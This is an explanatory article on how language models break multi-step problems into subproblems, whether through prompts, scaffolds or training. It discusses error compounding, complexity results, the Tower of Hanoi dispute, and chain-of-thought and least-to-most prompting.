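# Task decomposition in language model reasoning: trained into the model, or supplied by prompts and agents

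## What does it mean to break a problem into steps, and who does the breaking?

Task decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller problems, called subproblems, whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. The procedure that combines them is called the composition rule. For example, a builder can price a house by pricing each room and adding up the results. In research on large language models, the programs that generate text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the term covers several practices. A user can instruct the model to split the problem. A programmer can write software that divides the task and gives the model each piece separately. Or a developer can train the model to handle multi-step problems without such help.

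The choice between training decomposition into a model and supplying it through prompts or agents raises two questions. The first is which approach leaves fewer errors, under what conditions and with what resources. The second is whether written steps help people or other models find where the reasoning went wrong. A method might reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to find.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" to illustrate how two small answers make a larger one. The first step is to identify who issued the proclamation, King George III of Great Britain, and the second is to find the year he died, 1820. The steps have to happen in that order, because nobody can look up the year of death before knowing whose death it is. Researchers call such questions multi-hop.

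### One question, four ways to answer it

A prompt is the input a model receives, made up of the question and any accompanying instructions, examples or documents. The simplest prompt contains the question and an instruction to give only the answer, which *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a comparison of decomposition methods, words as "Please output the final answer directly." The model replies "1820". It generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token takes one run through the network, called a forward pass. The reply does not mention George III, so if the model identified him at all, it did so inside the network, where the user cannot see it. This question has only two links, but a language model usually cannot follow a long chain of reasoning within a single forward pass, according to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*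 (2026).

If the instruction is "Let's think step by step" instead, the model might reply, "King George III issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763. King George III died in 1820. The answer is 1820." This is a chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its answer in one continuous response. The model generates each sentence from the text so far, including what it has just written, so the king's name is already in that text when it generates the date.

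Whether a chain of thought counts as decomposition depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls it implicit decomposition, since the model writes solution steps without first naming any subproblems. Its example of explicit decomposition is least-to-most prompting, in which the model first breaks the question into simpler ones. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts embedded in software, uses stricter labelling instructions that distinguish thinking step by step from dividing a task into subtasks, and put prompts that dictate the division in a separate group. For the royal question, "think step by step" lets the model decide whether and how to split the question, "break this into sub-questions and answer each" lets it choose only the split, and "first name the issuer, then give the year of death" specifies the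 split. All of these are prompted decomposition in the broad sense, because the request is in the prompt and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change.

A scaffold is a program around the model that splits the task, makes several model calls and passes results between them. Here the program sends "Who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763?" and gets back "King George III". It inserts that name into a second question, "What year did ___ die?", sends it as a new call, and gets back "1820". The composition rule in this case is just to return the last answer.

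The scaffold differs from the chain of thought in what text is available to the model at each moment. A model's context window is all the text it can draw on while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to "working memory". A chain of thought sits in one window from start to finish. A scaffold can give each call a fresh window, so that the call about the year of death contains no mention of any proclamation. This keeps out irrelevant text, but it also means that nothing in the later call could expose a mistake in the earlier one. Designers can make the separation less strict. In Shin and colleagues' scaffold, the last call repeats the original question and lists the earlier answers, with a warning that these may be incorrect.

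Yang and colleagues sort decomposition methods by who writes the sub-questions. Human designers can fix the list in advance. This suits tasks with a known procedure and means the model doesn't have to plan, but a fixed list cannot adapt to an unusual input. The model can instead write the list when it receives the question, which is more flexible but less dependable. In a third approach, people write the outline and the model fills in the detail. In many experiments, researchers give the model a reference decomposition, which is a split they know to be correct. Ordinary users rarely have one, which matters when interpreting results that depend on it.

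*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system at the flexible end. Its scaffold stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model receives only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and a short excerpt from the start, and writes code that splits the text into pieces and calls a model on them. Suppose the royal question came with ten million words of colonial archives. The code might search for "Royal Proclamation", pass the matching passages to a model call that looks for the issuer, then search for the name that call returns. The model would write both searches while working on the question, rather than follow steps a programmer had written beforehand.

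External decomposition covers prompts and scaffolds, which split a problem from outside the model's weights. The label is imprecise when a model writes its own sub-questions on request, because the model is using a skill already in its weights. In that case, the request to split the problem and the machinery that carries out the split still come from outside.

In the remaining case, the trained model breaks the problem into steps itself. The user types only the question, without mentioning steps or running a program around the model, and still gets a good answer.

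### Three things "trained-in" can mean

Training changes the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as pre-training on a vast body of text and other data, followed by post-training to refine the result. Two relevant post-training methods are fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning on examples, developers pair inputs with the outputs they want and adjust the weights to make those outputs more likely. For the royal question, the target output could be "1820" or a full worked solution. Reinforcement learning needs no worked solution. The model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and developers adjust the weights to make the better-scoring kind of attempt more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. An attempt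 that ends in 1820 might earn one point and an attempt that ends in any other year none, whatever steps came before the answer.

Developers can use these tools to train a model to handle multi-step problems, building the ability into its weights. This is trained-in decomposition, a term that covers three quite different products.

A developer can train a model to answer in one pass. Shin and colleagues do this using the model's own answers as training targets. The current model answers "Who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763?", a program puts the name into the follow-up question, and the model answers that too. A filter then checks the form of the answers and whether they occur in the accompanying passages or the question, without using the correct answer. If the result passes, the model trains on the original question with "1820" as the target and no sub-questions in between. Decomposition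 is therefore used only to create the training data. The user pays for one short reply but sees only a year, with no intermediate steps to inspect.

A developer can also train a model to write out steps. The result is a reasoning model, which produces a long chain of thought before its answer whether or not the user asks for one. The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* describes two ways to train such a model, by imitation of curated reasoning and by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of the second.

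Imitation here is the fine-tuning already described, with whole reasoning traces as the targets. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) lists planning and reflection among the habits these traces are meant to teach. For the royal question, a reasoning model would name George III, perhaps check that no other monarch fits the date, and then give the year. The tokens it generates before the answer are called thinking tokens. Their number is a rough measure of computation, and Anthropic bills them as output.

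Training of this kind can also aim at an explicit list. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), a prompt forbids the model to solve the problem and tells it to list more than three subproblems; another prompt then has it solve the original with that list in hand. The researchers use the same prompts during reinforcement learning and afterwards, so the request comes from outside while training improves the response to it. (The prompts are for mathematics. The royal question, with its two hops, would need padding to fill the list.)

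Finally, a developer can train a model to call other models on subproblems. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI did so for its model K2.5, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) ranks as the most openly documented industrial case among those it covers. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how one model, the orchestrator, creates sub-agents, which are copies of a model, and gives each a task. Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents' weights stay frozen. Given the royal question, the orchestrator could send one sub-agent to find the issuer and another to find the year of death, but running them at the same time would not help, because the second task needs the answer to the first. With a list of twenty proclamations, it could usefully have sub-agents work on different proclamations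 at the same time.

A model that delegates still needs a program to place its calls, so training and scaffolds are not always alternatives. Zhang and colleagues run the same scaffold with models that only have instructions for it and with a small model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 recorded runs of a larger one. Prompting and training are also hard to separate. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the pre-training data for DeepSeek-R1's base model already contained chains of thought. Many current models also write steps without being told to. A claim that training beats prompting, or the reverse, therefore means little unless we know which kind of training it concerns and what the model could already do before that training.

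### Where an error gets in

A decomposition can fail if the problem is split badly, a sub-answer is wrong, or the sub-answers are combined incorrectly. All three errors are possible with the royal question.

A program that splits the problem carelessly might use two questions, first who issued the proclamation and then in what year that person came to the throne. Both replies, King George III and 1760, are correct, but the final answer is wrong because neither question was about a death. Yang and colleagues mention two more common forms of this fault, in which models writing the split leave out a subproblem that the answer needs or add an irrelevant one.

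Now suppose the split is sound but a sub-answer is wrong. Asked who issued the proclamation, the model answers "King George II", the grandfather and predecessor of George III. In the next call, the model is asked when George II died and correctly answers 1760. Only the misidentified king counts toward the per-step error rate, which is the probability that a step is wrong when everything before it is right. The date follows correctly from the wrong name. The name is the first wrong step, meaning the earliest one that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it.

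Illustrating an error in the combination step requires a slightly more complex split, because "return the last answer" is hard to get wrong. Suppose the scaffold splits the question into identifying the king, finding his birth date, and finding how long he lived. The correct birth date is 4 June 1738, and the correct lifespan is 81 years and 239 days. A rule that adds 81 to 1738 gives 1819. The sub-answers are correct and sufficient, but the rule ignores the 239 days, which carry the date into 1820.

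Shin and colleagues have an exact condition for this. Write $x$ for the full question, $\pi$ for the split into subproblems $x_1, \ldots, x_m$, $A$ for the composition rule and $f^{\star}$ for the function that returns the correct answer to any question. The composition is valid if

$$A(\pi, f^{\star}(x_1), \ldots, f^{\star}(x_m)) = f^{\star}(x),$$

that is, if correct answers at every step yield the correct answer to the whole. The condition suggests a test. Put in the correct sub-answers by hand and run the procedure again. If the final answer comes right, the fault lay in a sub-answer, as with George II. If it stays wrong, the fault lies in the split or the rule, and a more knowledgeable model will not cure it. The condition does not say which of the two is to blame. It is still worth finding out, because they may have different authors: in many scaffolds a model writes the split and a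 programmer writes the rule.

The test only works if someone can see the steps. Two of the failures above, the careless split and the wrong king, end in the same year, 1760. A scaffold's log would show which one occurred. A model trained to answer in one pass outputs only "1760", and if the wrong king was in its training data, the mistake is now in its weights. An outcome reward doesn't separate the two failures either, since both get zero. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes this difficulty in trained orchestrators, where one reward for the final result cannot isolate whether the split or the handling of a subtask caused the failure.

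A bad split can also produce a correct answer. Suppose the second sub-question asks when the king's reign ended instead of when he died. For George III, both happened in 1820, because he reigned until his death. For Edward VIII, who abdicated in 1936 and died in 1972, the answer would be wrong by 36 years. An outcome reward would give this split full credit on the George III question, reinforcing a bad habit. The Kimi Team notes that a correct final answer does not guarantee flawless work by the sub-agents. One response is to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. But they can judge only the written steps, and a model may write "King George III" without using that line to reach 1820. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

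## Why do steps help, and how do errors build up over them?

Language models answer many questions better when they write steps first, even though the steps give them no new facts. If a model writes "King George III" before answering "1820", the name came from its own weights. Researchers have proved some reasons for the improvement in simplified settings and tested others by experiment. But every step is also another chance to make a mistake, and those chances build up quickly over a long task.

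### Knowing both facts is not enough

Models often fail a question even though they know every fact needed to answer it. Press and colleagues (2022) called this the compositionality gap, after testing the GPT-3 family of models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models. They ask for each hop separately, then for the whole, and count the failures among the examples where both hops came out right:

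$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{whole right} \mid \text{both hops right}).$$

A wrong answer to the full question, such as 1760, adds to the gap only when the model correctly answers the separate questions of who issued the proclamation and when he died.

On four tasks with 100 examples each, the gap shrank from 72% to 39% as Meta's Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. Reasoning models had smaller gaps. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for its GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's R1 had 31%, compared with 41% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed the reasoning models 2,000 thinking tokens. They are reluctant to explain o4-mini's advantage because OpenAI has not published how it made the model.

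Large models have also become better at answering without written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) When the models answered immediately, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop questions, and Claude Opus 4's dropped from 31% to 7%. These figures aren't comparable to the gap figures because they include questions where the model lacked one of the facts.

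The ability to make an extra reasoning hop seems to emerge late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models that completed a sentence about a named person's birth year almost perfectly, but most scored near random guessing when the prompt required one extra hop to reach the person. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first.

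Researchers only partly understand what goes wrong inside the network. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies finding that a model often retrieves the linking fact correctly but fails to use it in its later layers. A model can also succeed when no link is visible in its internal states. When Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded those states in a small Llama model, they found the middle word in tasks like "give the Spanish for the opposite of this word", but no trace of the director when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director.

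### What one pass can compute

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, has a fixed number of layers, and each forward pass runs through them once. A layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but some tasks are sequential because each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, in a shell game with five cups and a long list of swaps, a model that answers immediately has to track the ball through every swap within its fixed number of layers. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, the next pass can read that position and handle just one swap.

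Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model may write before answering. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in $t(n)$ operations on inputs of length $n$, then some transformer can solve it by writing $t(n)$ tokens, so one written token can stand in for one operation. No transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens can solve a problem that needs more memory than $t(n) + \log n$.

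What a transformer can solve therefore depends heavily on the number of tokens it writes before answering. With none, essentially all known results put transformers inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input grows, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A logarithmic number, about twenty for an input of a million tokens, hardly helps, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem where it would. A number proportional to the input length is enough for the shell game and any other process with a fixed set of states. With a number proportional to the square of the input length, a transformer can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. If the number can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary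 computer solves in polynomial time.

The left side of the formula assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step. The claim that a single pass cannot do the same work depends on unproven conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. The theorem also concerns only what some setting of the weights could do, not whether training would produce that setting.

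Serial computation doesn't explain failures on the royal question either, since two lookups should fit easily into the dozens of layers of a large model. To explain those failures, we need to look at training.

### What training can find

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied a problem that a network can represent but struggles to learn. The input is a string of $d$ bits, and half of the positions have been secretly chosen. The task, called parity, is to report whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. For the string 10110101, with positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 chosen, the bits are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is even.

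The task is hard to learn because a learner that has found three of the four positions still does no better than chance, so its score doesn't show any progress. Wies and colleagues add intermediate labels: the parity of the first pair of chosen bits (odd), the parity of the second pair (odd), then the two combined (even). Each label is easy to learn because it depends on only two earlier values.

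They proved that with such labels, a simple network reaches any desired accuracy in a number of training updates that grows polynomially with $d$. Without them, its error stays close to one half unless the number of updates grows exponentially. The first result is for a recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. The second assumes full gradient descent, in which every update uses all the data. Other researchers have shown, however, that a noisier training method can learn parities from specially prepared starting weights.

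A transformer showed the same pattern. Without intermediate labels, it had learned nothing on 32-bit parity after more than two million training steps, but it learned the task easily with them. Parity is in TC⁰, so the limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass do not explain this failure.

Wies and colleagues extend the positive result to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, but only if the learner receives enough intermediate labels. Fine-tuning on worked solutions supplies these labels, while an outcome reward does not.

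### Facts that never met in training

People write about things that belong together. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France may never mention the climate of its capital. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use this example to argue that chains of thought help because training text is local in just this way. A model has seen A with B and B with C, and rarely A with C. If B carries all of A's influence on C, the model can still connect the ends:

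$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Their theorem covers a chain of variables in which the learner only observes neighbours together. The learner minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls its estimates towards a uniform distribution. It has no evidence about how two non-neighbouring variables are related, so its direct estimate for them is exactly uniform. Estimating through the variables in between always brings the expected estimate closer to the truth.

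Real text isn't a chain, so Prystawski and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, with a million samples from each. They made sure that certain pairs of variables never appeared in the same training sample, then asked the model to predict one from the other. When the samples showed small neighbourhoods of related variables, the model's estimates were clearly better if it predicted the intermediate variables first. The estimates were almost equally good whether the experimenters supplied a reference decomposition or the model chose its own intermediate variables, but predicting irrelevant variables first didn't improve them.

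The advantage of steps vanished when the samples showed nearly all variables at once, because direct prediction then did as well. It also vanished when the variables that appeared together had little influence on one another, because the model learned no reliable links to chain together. For pairs that had often appeared together in the local samples, direct prediction was almost perfect. Direct prediction from complete samples, with no pairs kept apart, needed more than three times as much training data to match local samples combined with steps.

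Experiments on two-hop facts fit this account. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them without written steps, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text gave single facts about everyone and, for some people, also combined facts, such as the birthday of the person's friend.

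The models recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy. On questions that required combining facts, they scored 1 or 2% under all nine training recipes when the people involved had appeared only in single-fact text. For people who had appeared in text that combined facts, the best recipe reached 76% on new questions. Accuracy without written steps was still 2% when the training text always named the intermediate friend. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general skill of combining facts. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, so larger models may well behave differently. They also did not try reinforcement learning.

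### How errors multiply

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$ and a single error ruins the result. A run of $s$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^s$. At 99.8% per step, a thousand steps give

$$0.998^{1000} \approx 0.135,$$

so about one run in seven comes out clean. The formula can also be turned around. The length at which success falls to one half is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is about 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the achievable task roughly ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an economic conclusion from this: small gains on tests of short tasks can hide large gains in the length of work a model can finish.

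The chance of a flawless run is always the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_s$, where $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is right when all earlier steps are right. The formula $p^s$ assumes that these probabilities are equal. Researchers who measure $p$ by testing steps in isolation also assume that the preceding text does not affect accuracy. The formula also does not account for a model correcting its own mistakes.

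The result changes considerably when some steps are more likely to succeed than others. If 996 of a thousand steps are certain to succeed and the other four succeed half the time, the average success rate per step is still 99.8%, but the whole run succeeds only one time in sixteen. If 998 steps are certain to succeed and the model always gets the other two wrong, the average is again 99.8%, but the run never succeeds.

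In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of checkers swap sides along a row. They gave the models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time from a given position. The models made almost no errors on most steps. But on a few steps, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers a side, and so was GPT-5.2 at 15. The models typically lost or added a checker when copying out a long row of the same colour. Different models failed on largely different steps. A model tends to repeat the same mistake at the same step, so voting among several of its attempts does not remove the mistake.

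A bound that Wies and colleagues use in their proof is safer than $p^s$ because it doesn't assume that errors are independent or that every step has the same error rate. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured with correct earlier steps supplied. With a thousand steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand per step, the final answer is wrong at most 10% of the time. At one in five hundred, the sum is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

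### Adding numbers for a long time

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that supplies the plan and all the knowledge needed, so any failure is in carrying out the plan. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model must look up their values and add them to a running total.

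With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy per turn would be about 95.5% or less, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, even though later turns required no more knowledge than earlier ones.

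To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still close to perfect. They made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too. One plausible reason is that training to predict text teaches a model to continue in the same way as the preceding text, including its mistakes.

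Self-conditioning makes recovery harder in tasks where an early mistake could be repaired, such as programming or web research, because a model that has made one mistake is more likely to make another. It cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated agent failures and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 48% of those in ALFWorld, a household simulation, resembled self-conditioning. They admit that these judgements are subjective.

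Asking for a chain of thought in the prompt did not fix the problem. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did avoid it, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. But their earlier reasoning is also removed from the history between turns, so they may start afresh each time. Ordinary models improved when the researchers showed them only the last few turns, which gives some support to the second explanation. Dropping older turns works in this task because the latest total is all the next turn needs from the history. The evidence on reasoning models comes from one model family and one artificial task.

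A further experiment measured how many words a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six. DeepSeek-R1 could add more than a hundred. The table gives the figures for four reasoning models from 2025 and the error rate each figure would imply if $p^s$ held exactly.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
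|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

In principle a transformer could add a list of numbers in parallel, and future training might teach it to. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which most theorists believe cannot be shortened by working in parallel. Models without written reasoning failed to multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again let them handle much longer chains.

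### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The running totals were partly a response to an argument about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found that reasoning models fail at this and similar puzzles once the puzzles grow large enough. Even giving the models an explicit solution strategy helped little, as Pushkin and Abbé report. Shojaee and colleagues took the failures as a sign that the apparent reasoning was an illusion.

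One objection is that a model that has to list every move can run out of permitted output before it makes any mistake, since ten disks require 1,023 moves and fifteen require 32,767. A grader who checks only for a complete list will mark running out of output the same as a wrong move. In another reply, Opus and Lawsen (2025) reported that the same models could write a short program that produces the full solution, which means they have the algorithm.

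Sinha and colleagues add that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, which suggests they had trouble carrying it out. This seems the better reading of the evidence. It also makes the result of supplying the strategy less surprising, since a model that already has the right plan gains little from being given it again. But the reply about code doesn't show that models can write out the full solution themselves, because the computer running the program executes the moves. Many real tasks also have steps that no program can carry out.

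The puzzle has since become less of an obstacle. Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini the strategy, allowed no outside tools, and asked it for single moves. With up to 12 disks, no step had an error rate above 8%, and they found no persistently hard steps like those in Checkers Jumping. Voting on each move is well suited to errors spread this evenly, and Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues (2025) with a breakthrough on the puzzle using that method. Writing out the whole solution in one response is far more demanding. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, so a model needs an error rate of about 1 in 5,900 moves to finish half of its runs without a mistake.

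### When reasoning models did worse

In the tasks so far, the model already knew the procedure or was given it. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models to discover the rules themselves. They invented variants of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack, each mixing familiar rules with hidden special ones. For example, a chess piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The model saw a short record of play, typically 10 to 12 moves in chess, and had to state the rules.

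Most of the eight models identified more than 90% of the familiar rules. On the special rules, the four reasoning models did worse than the four non-reasoning models. For one special rule in chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 55 to 65% of cases, while their reasoning counterparts succeeded in less than 25%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the models also differ in size. The researchers ran a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion. GPT-4o was also both one of the models tested and the judge of whether a stated rule matched the true one. However, the size difference cannot fully explain the results if OpenAI's o3 also fell behind GPT-4o.

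Jin and colleagues sorted the failed reasoning into three types. In a breakdown error, the model poses the wrong subproblem, for example by focusing on an irrelevant feature of the cards. In a solving error, the subproblem is sensible but the model answers it incorrectly. In a summary error, the model stops too early or too late and commits to a bad conclusion. Solving errors made up between 79% and 95% of failures, depending on the game and the model. The most common solving error was needless arithmetic, such as treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers. Breakdown errors peaked at 14%, in Texas Hold'em, and summary errors stayed below 8%.

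Their explanation treats reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. If $e_k$ is the distance from the truth after step $k$, then

$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k \alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k \varepsilon_k.$$

$\alpha_k$ measures how well the subproblem is aimed, $\varepsilon_k$ is the noise in its answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight the model gives to that answer. A well-aimed step shrinks the old error but adds some noise, while a step aimed the wrong way ($\alpha_k < 0$) enlarges the error. Jin and colleagues use this model to derive an ideal number of steps, beyond which further reasoning does harm.

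That conclusion depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions. If the weight and the aim stay constant, the expected squared error moves steadily towards a fixed level and never turns back up. The conclusion therefore holds only if the weight or the aim varies from step to step, and the games do not establish that either varies as required. The low share of summary errors also suggests that stopping at the wrong time was a minor cause of failure in these games.

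Improving the steps had a clearer benefit. Without changing the models' weights, Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a fixed template for splitting the problem, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together these changes raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40%, and the reasoning models then overtook the models without reasoning training in most games.

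## Does prompting a model to decompose still reduce errors?

Since 2022, researchers have been designing prompts like the template that helped reasoning models discover hidden rules in chess and dice. Early ones raised scores by tens of percentage points without changing the model's weights, but they were used on models that seldom wrote out their reasoning unless asked. Many current models do so without being asked, so a prompt can add less and its effect is harder to measure.

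### Showing the steps, or asking for them

A few-shot prompt places solved examples, normally just questions with their answers, before the question to be solved. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working between the question and the answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. Before giving the answer, 11, the example shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model reads eight such examples and then answers a new question in the same way. With these examples, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM on GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

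The method helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they were given plain examples. Even large models gained little or nothing on problems with a single step.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helps only because it gives the model more computation. They had the model write a row of dots before its answer, equal in length to the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps. Reasoning written after the answer did not help either. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that more tokens make more computation possible, but these models benefited only when the tokens contained some reasoning and came before the answer.

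In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no worked examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then made a second call to extract the final answer. With text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic test. It fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Prompting with eight hand-written worked examples still did better on GSM8K, at 48.7%.

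### Asking for a plan

Kojima's prompt, "Let's think step by step", does not tell the model to decide how to divide a problem before solving it. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 100 GSM8K problems that a later GPT-3 model had answered with this prompt. Of the 46 the model got wrong, it misunderstood the problem in 27, left out a step in 12, and miscalculated in 7.

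The replacement prompt in "Plan-and-Solve Prompting" is an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan, and carry it out step by step. A longer version adds instructions to extract the relevant variables and pay attention to calculation.

| Errors in 100 problems | Step by step | Plan first | Plan first, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| Missing step | 12 | 10 | 7 |
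| Calculation | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Planning slightly reduced omissions but did not reduce misunderstandings, the most common error, and the differences amounted to only a few problems. On the whole GSM8K test, the longer prompt scored 59.3%, compared with 56.4% for the shorter one. Its average over six arithmetic tests was 76.7%, compared with 70.4%. Sampling ten answers and taking the majority raised the longer prompt's GSM8K score by another 15 points, about five times the gain from planning.

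Press and colleagues, who named the compositionality gap, proposed a prompt called self-ask to narrow it. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write a follow-up question, answer it, and continue until it can answer the original. On the royal question, the model would write and answer the same two sub-questions that a scaffold sends separately, but in one response. Because the layout is fixed, a program can easily intercept each follow-up question and send it to a search engine. Khandelwal and Pavlick still found the gap in the models they tested, which are newer than GPT-3.

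### Least-to-most, one word at a time

Chain-of-thought examples work best when the new problem is about as long as the examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant for longer problems. The model first lists easier subproblems, then answers them in order with all the earlier answers in its prompt.

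One of their tests asks for the last letters of a list of words, joined together. For "royal, issue, king, dies", the model's decomposition stage produces growing sublists: "royal", then "royal, issue", then "royal, issue, king", then the full list. The scaffold sends these back one at a time. The answers to the first three are "l", "le" and "leg". By the last call, the prompt already shows that "royal, issue, king" gives "leg", so the model only has to find the last letter of "dies" and add it to get "legs".

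A chain of thought for the same four-word list names all four last letters and then joins them at once. The difference is slight with four words, but with twelve the chain of thought has to join twelve letters at once, while least-to-most prompting still adds one letter per call. Zhou and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model two worked examples, one with two words and one with three, and tested it on 500 lists of each length.

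| Words in list | Answer only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

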